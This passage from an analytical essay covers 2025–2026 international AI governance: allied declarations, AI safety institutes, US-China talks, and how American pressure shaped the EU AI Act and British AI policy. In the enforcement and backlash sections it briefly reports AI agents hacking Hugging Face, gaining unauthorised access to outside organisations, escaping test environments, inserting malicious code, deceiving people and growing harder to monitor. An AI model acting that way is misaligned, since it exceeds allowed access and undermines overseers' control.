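- UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore a new international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

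The first request is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, because the leaders called on companies to develop the procedures but did not promise to pass laws requiring them. The European Commission had the most power to act of any signatory, because the AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The third request is also cautious, since the leaders asked states only to "explore" an institution.

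The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), shows that the call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Denmark. By the afternoon of 22 September, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed.

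*Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reported that the United States abstained and noted that the call resembled Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body. American officials had already rejected such an institution at the UN and in Delhi, so the abstention could be explained without a new dispute. Trump had also dismissed warnings about AI a week earlier.

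The absence of Britain and France is harder to explain, because both soon supported similar measures. That same week, Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a plan he later called the Manchester Compact. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted his own AI meeting seven weeks later. Even without a dispute with Washington, the two governments may have stayed out because they disagreed with parts of the Nordic text or preferred to lead their own initiatives.

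The list of signatories also fits the leaders' own explanation, that recent incidents had alarmed them, better than it fits an anti-American coalition. Denmark had a serious grievance over Greenland, but the leaders of Kazakhstan and Kenya and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed too.

### The Paris Call

About 50 leaders, executives and experts took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

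US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Ten companies were on the first list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on that list but not on the Dutch one.

Only five of the countries on the September launch list appear among the nine Paris signatories. France, Britain and Japan joined, but Germany, Australia, Spain and the European Commission, all on the September list, did not sign in Paris. South Korea was on neither list. Within two months, allied governments had formed two overlapping coalitions, and neither included all the main allies, even excluding the United States.

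The Paris Call is more detailed than the September call, but weaker on testing. In it, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with existing practices. In September, the leaders had asked for mandatory testing.

Developers also promised to build controls that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages could matter a great deal because a company's most capable system may be unreleased, and most duties under the AI Act begin only when a model goes on the market. Governments promised confidential channels for employees who want to report dangers. Both groups promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to publish non-sensitive test results.

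Other parts depend on national law. Signatories committed to comply with rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so this promise adds nothing in a country with no such standards. Developers went no further than to "acknowledge" the risk of open models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

Versions of the declaration differ slightly. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent tasks. The Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification, or checking that participants do what they have promised. But the declaration does not make any organisation responsible for this. It also contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

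### The network of institutes

The technical work has a steadier record than the declarations. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean specialists led its first joint test, on an open model made by Meta. In a second exercise, the network tested two open models in ten languages and found that their safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The third was the July 2025 test of AI agents. Developers could sell their models without passing any of these tests.

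The institutes' names and purposes changed with politics. Three days after the Paris summit of 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. The change brought Britain's wording on AI closer to that of the United States. It also matched Britain's complaint that the Paris statement had neglected national security, so it is unclear whether Britain was motivated more by alignment with the United States or by its own security concerns.

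The United States went further in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute now had to cooperate with allied testers while opposing some of their governments' laws.

American participation appears to have fallen and then recovered. The American institute helped lead the first joint test and was not listed for the third, but by December 2025 it was hosting the network in San Diego. The change of administration, which disrupted the institute and gave it new priorities, most likely explains the gap. A deliberate boycott seems unlikely given the later cooperation.

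The network's recovery may not last. Euronews' *Le centre américain de sécurité de l'IA CAISSI sans direction* (November 2026) reported that the American centre had no director and that the White House was drawing it closer. Technical cooperation can survive political quarrels partly because few politicians notice it. A centre under closer White House control may be less free to cooperate with allies during a dispute, though it could also have more authority when the president wants cooperation.

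The Paris Call said the network could help make evaluations comparable across countries. If its signatories create the shared collection of test methods and results they promised, they will probably use guidance based on American work, although the American government did not sign.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States was also preparing to discuss AI with China. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues gave their forecasts for the talks in *AI Safety* (2026) on the day the Nordic call appeared. Kevin Allison expected, at best, a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. Emily Otto saw more common ground on loss of control, since neither government would want an AI system that improved itself in ways nobody could stop.

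Allison's forecast was close. Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

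By late 2026, the American government had announced an AI incident channel with China, its main rival, but had not signed its allies' declaration on sharing warnings. This is probably less bad for the allies than it looks, because the United States already shares intelligence and cybersecurity warnings with many of them through other channels, whereas it had no such trust with China.

Washington and Beijing could still settle important questions without the allies. The two governments can run a hotline by themselves, but enforcing a limit on training would depend on the allies that supply the chip industry. Allies are therefore easiest to leave out while the talks remain modest. If the talks became ambitious, Washington would need their help and might ask them to enforce terms they had no part in writing.

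### Did disputes stop coordination or redirect it?

Under Trump, coordination stopped in some places and continued in others. The American refusals in Paris and in autumn 2026 are consistent with the view that disputes stop allies from coordinating. So is the lapse of the Trade and Technology Council, which last met in April 2024 and did not resume under Trump. But the United States signed the Delhi declaration soon after the Greenland crisis, and it rejoined the network's work while still attacking European digital laws.

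Another reading is that disputes push coordination into technical work and smaller groups. There are many examples of such work in 2026:

- Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI. The Cabinet Office published the text as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations.
- Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it leads Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers from the region also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty.
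- The G7 invited the heads of frontier AI companies to meet its leaders at Évian in France, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes.
- The EU and the United States began planning a technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an EU spokesman set one condition, that European laws were "not up for negotiation". A week earlier, the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains.

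The examples show that smaller groups are active, but not that disputes created them. The network of institutes and the Trade and Technology Council both began before the second Trump administration. Britain and Norway based their agreement on a partnership from December 2024. Governments often prefer small groups even without a dispute, because fewer participants have to agree. To show that disputes were the cause, researchers would have to use process tracing to establish that officials chose a smaller forum because a larger one had failed.

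Some coordination moved to smaller groups, but the larger ones also continued. The UN brought its 193 members together in Geneva in July 2026, and more countries signed the September call than the narrower Paris Call. The clearest change is that allies went ahead without the United States.

The requirements a text places on developers explain the American signatures better than the state of transatlantic relations does. Since January 2025, the administration has accepted voluntary declarations and work on measurement, and has refused texts that would strengthen outside authority over American companies. The main exception is the 2025 Paris statement, which the administration refused even though it required very little and was much like a text the administration signed a year later. The administration was then three weeks old and wanted to announce a change of direction, which may explain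 the refusal.

Despite this pattern, disputes may have kept allied governments from trying harder to win American support, or made them more willing to act alone. Comparing signatures cannot show proposals that officials abandoned before publication.

Putnam's theory implies that disputes should damage binding limits sooner than they damage joint testing. Testing did survive disputes better than political agreement, but the United States and its allies have never had a joint binding limit on AI developers. The record is therefore consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

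Allied governments have also begun to deal directly with American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not. On the same day, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reported that Burnham had offered the expertise of Britain's institute. Dealing with the companies lets allies work around an unwilling administration, but this approach is fragile, because the September dispute over British testing showed that the White House could put pressure on the same companies.

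### Whether any text constrained a developer

There is no clear public case of a developer delaying, restricting or stopping a model because one of these six texts required it. Most of the texts could hardly have had that effect, because they contained no specific requests to companies.

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish policies on severe AI risks by the Paris summit. By March 2025, the research group METR had counted twelve companies with such policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so for the leading developers the promise mostly confirmed what they were already doing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. The timing is good evidence that a voluntary promise with a deadline made some companies write down their limits, but it doesn't show whether those limits later led any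 company to hold back a model.

The Bletchley summit may have had a more practical effect through Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched around the same time. The institute's tests can lead companies to fix vulnerabilities, although companies can refuse the tests or ignore the results.

The Paris Call could go further, because its promise of shutdown controls covers models that a company is still training or using internally. But it sets no deadline for developers to show that the controls work, and no government has agreed to check them.

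## European AI law under American pressure

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand evidence of a developer's safety work and punish a developer that falls short, which no government can do under the joint declarations. The law is therefore a good test of how an ally's pressure affects a real constraint. American officials attacked European digital rules throughout 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act. Most of the dates, documents and insiders' accounts suggest that the postponement had causes within Europe rather than American pressure, and the duties on frontier developers survived.

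Many of the American attacks concerned other European measures:

- The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large online platforms deal with illegal content and explain how they moderate what users post.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how dominant technology companies can treat competitors and customers.
- Several European countries tax the revenue of large online companies, mostly American ones, through digital services taxes.

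### What American officials objected to

*Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes most of the American campaign up to early 2026. The table shows the campaign's main steps, including later ones.

| Date | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump tells trade officials to consider investigating countries with digital services taxes | Taxes |
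| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU objects to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies | Taxes and digital rules in general |
| November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the EU must relax its digital rules to get lower steel and aluminium tariffs | Digital rules in general, and cases against Google, Microsoft and Amazon |
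| December 2025 | The State Department bars former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from the United States | DSA |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens a 100 percent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes | Taxes |
| July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation of the EU | Fines on technology companies |

Only the April 2025 letter dealt with the AI Act itself. Bloomberg reported that the letter urged the Commission not to adopt the code as drafted, but American officials announced no penalty for going ahead. The later threats came with penalties, but mostly concerned other laws. More than 60 percent of American officials' X posts criticising European digital rules mentioned censorship or free speech, according to Velliet, which suggests they were aimed at the DSA. Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the visa bans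 in the same terms and said he was ready to extend them.

The events of summer 2026 followed the same pattern. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* concerns only taxes. In July, US lawmakers asked Trump for a trade investigation, naming the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days later, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, a part of American trade law that can lead to tariffs, and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission had just fined Google for breaking the DMA (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*).

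Threats did influence some of these other policies. Velliet reports that the Commission held back fines on Apple and Meta in spring 2025, as trade talks were about to begin. That September, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, delayed a fine on Google against the advice of the competition commissioner. After these short delays, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million and Google €2.95 billion.

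France made a larger concession, over its digital services tax. In October 2025 its parliament considered raising the tax, and members of the US Congress sent a letter threatening "aggressive retaliatory action". French wine and spirits producers, who feared tariffs on their exports, campaigned against the increase, and champagne producers attached the Congress members' letter to their own. France then dropped the plan. This is an example of Putnam's issue linkage, because the threat gave an industry with no other stake in the tax a reason to oppose it. To find similar linkage in the case of the AI Act, researchers should look for a specific threat, a group with something to lose, and a decision that changed soon afterwards.

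### The liability proposal

The Commission proposed an AI liability law in September 2022 to help people sue when AI harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. The law would have constrained developers through the cost of losing in court.

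On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission adopted a work programme in which it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It prepares such programmes well in advance, although the shared date has encouraged the idea that the speech caused the withdrawal. The Commission's stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. Trump's order about digital services taxes came ten days later.

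Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that week that Europe was cutting rules to attract investment, not giving in to American pressure. She would have had good reason to say so even if Europe were giving in, so the proposal's earlier history is stronger evidence for her account. Member governments had made little progress on it in more than two years, and Euronews reported in a July 2024 headline that the incoming Parliament was working on AI liability "despite lobby concerns". Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, said the withdrawal would benefit only Big Tech.

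Company lobbying and a long deadlock therefore explain the withdrawal better than American coercion does, although a hostile new administration may have made the Commission less willing to keep trying. Victims still have some protection under a separate law on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It covers software and AI, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data.

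### The code of practice

The code of practice is a better test because the American government objected to it directly. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from about a thousand participants, to set out how providers of general-purpose models could comply with the AI Act. They missed the deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and developers that sign it promise to:

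- write a safety framework that defines which risks they will accept, and follow it;
- assess the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions;
- report serious incidents to the authorities.

The Commission kept this chapter, and the legal duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. This suggests that American pressure did not decide the matter, although the Commission had strong reasons to give way that summer. Two days after it published the code, Trump threatened the EU with 30 percent tariffs from 1 August. Velliet notes that about 50 chief executives, including those of ASML, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, had also just asked for the AI Act to be suspended.

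OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law. Meta's refusal suggests that the EU had not weakened the code enough to satisfy every large American company. American objections may have contributed to the two-month delay, but so may the large number of participants. The delay had little effect, because the code was ready before the duties began.

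The EU and the United States reached their trade deal on 27 July and published a joint statement on 21 August. The two sides agreed in the statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU promised not to charge online companies for using telecom networks. According to Velliet, the EU deliberately kept the DSA and DMA out of the negotiations. The statement contains no promise to change the AI Act. But American officials could call almost any digital rule an unjustified barrier, and within days Trump threatened new tariffs over digital rules and taxes.

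### The Digital Omnibus

In early July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for a different part of the law, the rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws.

In the Commission's version, the start date depended on technical standards and guidance that tell companies how to comply. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, most high-risk duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that this material was available, and duties for AI built into regulated products after twelve months. If the material never appeared, the duties would have begun in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

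Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for fixed dates instead (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*). Parliament and the member governments eventually agreed on the dates the Commission had proposed as the latest possible ones. Companies gained certainty, but the duties could no longer start early if the standards were ready.

Talks between Parliament and the governments broke down once, mainly over machinery and medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*). The two sides reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (Sidley, *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*). The governments adopted it on 29 June (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, also amends the EU's laws on aviation safety and machinery (Cuatrecasas,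 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
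| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The new regulation also made the AI Act stricter in places. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists newly banned uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The Office now supervises many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as is the case for the main products of the leading American developers. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause in European AI regulation.

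### Coercion, competitiveness or lobbying

The Omnibus kept the duties on models with systemic risk, which weigh most heavily on American companies. If American threats had produced the Omnibus, the EU would probably have cut those duties. Lutnick also made his demand on 24 November 2025, five days after the Commission published its proposal, and the visa bans came a month after that. Neither could have caused the proposal, though both could have influenced the negotiations that followed.

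The proposal followed both Trump's threats of August 2025 and a long European discussion. In October 2024, before Trump won the election, the EU's national leaders asked its institutions to act on competitiveness as a priority. The Council of the EU cites that request as background to the Omnibus in a statement republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Virkkunen said in June 2025 that the EU might have to postpone parts of the AI Act if the standards were late. In July a Danish minister called for a simpler AI Act, according to Euronews. Denmark was then in a dispute with Trump over Greenland, so it had no obvious wish to do Washington a favour. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had made competitiveness a priority in Brussels, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed to delay two months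 later.

The best evidence for American influence is a Financial Times report, published shortly before the proposal, that quoted a senior EU official as saying Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. American preferences therefore reached the people working on the changes. The delay to the high-risk rules already had European support, but a Commission under pressure might have chosen it because it was the easiest concession to defend at home. Velliet concludes that the weight of American influence is "hard to untangle" from that of Europe's own priorities.

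If the EU was instead acting out of worry about competitiveness, it should have helped the many European companies that make or use high-risk systems and kept the duties on a handful of mostly foreign developers. This matches the outcome well. Negotiations were held up over medical devices and machinery, which are important European industries that have little to do with frontier AI. The deal also obliges the Commission to help makers of regulated products comply with as little burden as possible.

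A more mundane reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what compliance required. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as part of the official reasoning. The late standards could have justified some delay even without worries about competitiveness, but they don't explain the special treatment of machinery.

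The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. The big platforms have increased their EU lobbying spending by a third since 2023, with Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon among the top spenders. Velliet reports that technology companies met Commission representatives more than once a day on average in the first half of 2025. If the biggest spenders had got what they wanted, the duties on general-purpose models would have been among the first to go. They did benefit, because they also sell high-risk systems and the Commission proposed more time for watermarking AI-generated content as well.

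Lobbying by European industry almost certainly mattered more, but it is hard to separate from the worry about competitiveness. When Airbus and Mercedes-Benz ask for relief, officials can honestly describe granting it as good for Europe. Researchers would need drafts and meeting records to tell whether officials adopted particular changes from companies or had already decided on them.

On this evidence, the EU would probably have delayed the high-risk duties even if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on or somewhat longer. Putnam's theory predicts much the same, because European industry already wanted the change. If some officials hoped that the Omnibus would satisfy Washington, it failed to do so, since Trump announced the trade investigation on the day the regulation was published.

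### The complaint about costs to American companies

American critics of the AI Act also make an economic argument, separate from censorship, that American companies will pay most of the cost of complying. Nagrath (2026) makes this argument in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours the technology industry. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European. American companies also supply many of the high-risk systems that European hospitals and police forces use.

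The size of the possible fines makes this worse. The law caps them at a share of a company's worldwide turnover, up to 7 percent for the most serious violations. Nagrath points out that Microsoft's turnover in 2025 was $281.7 billion, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. A 7 percent fine would be $19.7 billion, more than the AI business brings in annually. Even the 3 percent limit for general-purpose models would allow a fine of about $8.5 billion, or two thirds of that revenue.

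Chinese developers avoid most of these costs because they sell so little in Europe, where their chatbots receive 0.03 percent of traffic. They can spend the money they save on research or winning customers elsewhere. Nagrath fears that the law will help China catch up, and wants Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington.

The figures fairly describe who is exposed, but unequal exposure isn't discrimination. American chatbots have more than 95 percent of the European traffic, which is why American companies both bear most of the cost and earn most of the revenue. Mistral and Chinese companies have to follow the same rules, and Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the Commission had also sent information requests to some Chinese companies (InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026)).

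The complaint about worldwide turnover is stronger, but a limit based only on European AI revenue might be too low to deter a company that expects to earn far more from winning the AI race. Maximum fines are also a poor guide to likely ones. Google's €2.95 billion fine in 2025 was about 1 percent of its parent company's annual revenue, under competition rules that allow up to 10 percent.

Virkkunen mainly defends regulation by arguing that it creates the trust innovation depends on. That is plausible for hospitals or banks choosing an AI system, but harder to show for a frontier developer whose products already dominate the market. A more direct defence is that the duties could prevent harm to Europeans. Nagrath doesn't weigh compliance costs against that possible benefit, an omission that became more serious in the summer of 2026.

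### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information weeks after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of released models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

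The Commission's tone soon hardened. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the two incidents. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

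The Commission chose two of the most important American developers for its first known investigation under these rules, less than three months after Trump announced his own investigation of the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that American pressure had neutralised the law. Still, asking for information commits the Commission to very little. A fine or a restriction on a leading American model would be a much better test of whether it fears retaliation.

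Many Europeans think enforcement is too slow. Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said it was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission had neglected AI liability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports these remarks and summarises a New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews. According to the article, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly and were worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow.

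In November, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to take every step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' statements about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own reports.

American pressure could be slowing enforcement without any change to the law. Officials who expect a fine to provoke a tariff may delay it by requesting more documents. But there are simpler explanations for slow enforcement: the AI Office's evaluation unit is small, the enforcement powers are four months old, and it is uncertain whether the law covers the incidents. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in the press say the Commission cannot act on them because of the law's exemption for research and testing, which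 dates from 2024, before Trump returned to office.

The geopolitical worry reported by the New York Times is better evidence of American influence, but it concerns new rules. American threats may have done more to discourage the EU from proposing further constraints than to weaken the ones it had. This effect is hard to trace because there are no drafts to compare when officials never write a proposal.

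The distinction between the AI Act and the platform laws may also matter less in future. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so OpenAI must assess its risks to elections, minors and fundamental rights. The next American threat over the DSA could therefore directly concern a frontier developer.

### Sovereignty and signs of a backlash

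European leaders responded to the American campaign by asserting their sovereignty. "We set our own standards. We set our own regulations," von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2025. Parliament was slow to approve the trade deal, and some of its members wanted to use the anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that allows the EU to retaliate against economic threats. Others revived the idea of a digital regulator independent of the Commission, which foreign governments would find harder to pressure, according to Velliet. In opinion polls, large majorities supported keeping digital laws even if that harmed relations with Washington.

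Little of this anger turned into support for stricter AI rules. The same Parliament voted to delay the high-risk duties, with 89 percent of votes cast in favour. Members could resent American threats over the DSA and still think the AI Act was too much trouble for European manufacturers. Not everyone resented the threats. Far-right members of the European Parliament repeated American accusations of censorship, and Poland's nationalist president, Karol Nawrocki, used similar language when he vetoed the national law to implement the DSA. The backlash was strongest on digital sovereignty, where it helped build support for the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package.

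The EU became more ambitious on frontier AI during 2026. In early October, Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. Trump had called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". Uuk reports that Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition to international regulation, praised the AI Act, and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies. In an interview published that week, she predicted that countries unwilling to regulate would soon return to the issue.

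Virkkunen justified this pledge by citing the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She also asked for an agreement that would include the United States, whereas a nationalist backlash would more likely have led her to demand that Europe act alone. There is therefore little reason to read the pledge as a reaction to American criticism. At least in public, the disputes had not made the Commission less willing to constrain AI jointly with its ally.

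After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, von der Leyen suggested discussing international AI rules with American legislators, but warned that progress would be slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump and American voters' anger at technology companies would make a global pact more likely. The Commission was now looking for American partners who wanted more regulation than their president did, after almost two years in which American officials had sought out Europeans who disliked European digital law.

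## AI policy in Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea

The EU was able to keep its legal obligations on frontier developers partly because few companies want to lose a market of about 450 million people. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea also depend on American technology and military protection, but the largest of them, Japan, has only about 123 million people. If American pressure discourages governments from passing AI safety laws, the effect should be easiest to see in countries like these. Britain's case is the best documented of the four, and the only one in which insiders have blamed Washington for the delay of a frontier AI law.

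### Britain's missing AI bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it planned a bill that would have required these companies to submit their models for testing by Britain's AI institute, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. The bill was due before Christmas 2024, but in February 2025 ministers delayed it until at least the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American companies.

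Many publications linked the delay to the UK's AI bill to Trump, but several of them relied on one Guardian article, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025) credits that article, as does TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, which says anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration. These sources may well have been right, but they may also have been supporters of the bill who hoped to embarrass ministers into publishing it.

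The bill had already missed its first date when Trump took office in January 2025. American influence may still have contributed to that delay, since Trump had won the election in November and ministers could guess what his policies would be. Computing attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new administration, which, if correct, means Britain changed its policy before anyone had threatened it.

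The next delay had a clearer domestic cause. Artists were protesting against the government's plans to let AI companies train on copyrighted work, and ministers decided to replace the short bill with a broader one that would also cover copyright. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reported that the broader bill would probably not appear until after May 2026. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any AI bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). American pressure therefore explains the first few months of delay better than the year and a half that followed.

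### The institute's new name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that Britain's AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. US Vice President JD Vance accused European governments of suppressing free speech at the same conference that day. The renamed institute was not to focus on bias or free speech, but Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work would not change. These statements could both be true, because the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

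Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained part of the institute's job. The institute also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and making child abuse images.

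Britain gave up little of its work on frontier risk when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name may even have protected that work, because the institute needed to cooperate with an American administration that disliked the word "safety". On the day of the change, Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government, mainly on using AI in public services, and promised to keep working with the institute to evaluate Anthropic's models.

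The institute lost more from the missing bill than from its new name, because its testing remained voluntary. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) notes that no British regulator can test a model before release or block it. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). The bill would have let the institute require testing from any company that wanted to sell in Britain. It could not have overridden an American order to withhold a model, but it would have put the company in a dispute between two governments, which Washington would have had to consider.

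### The technology deal and the digital services tax

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. On AI, the two governments agreed to do joint research, align their policies, develop standards together and promote exports of models and data centres. American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*).

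The United States suspended the deal three months later. According to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), American officials were frustrated by three British policies:

- The digital services tax takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.
- The Online Safety Act makes online platforms protect users, especially children, from illegal and harmful content.
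- Food standards keep out some American farm products.

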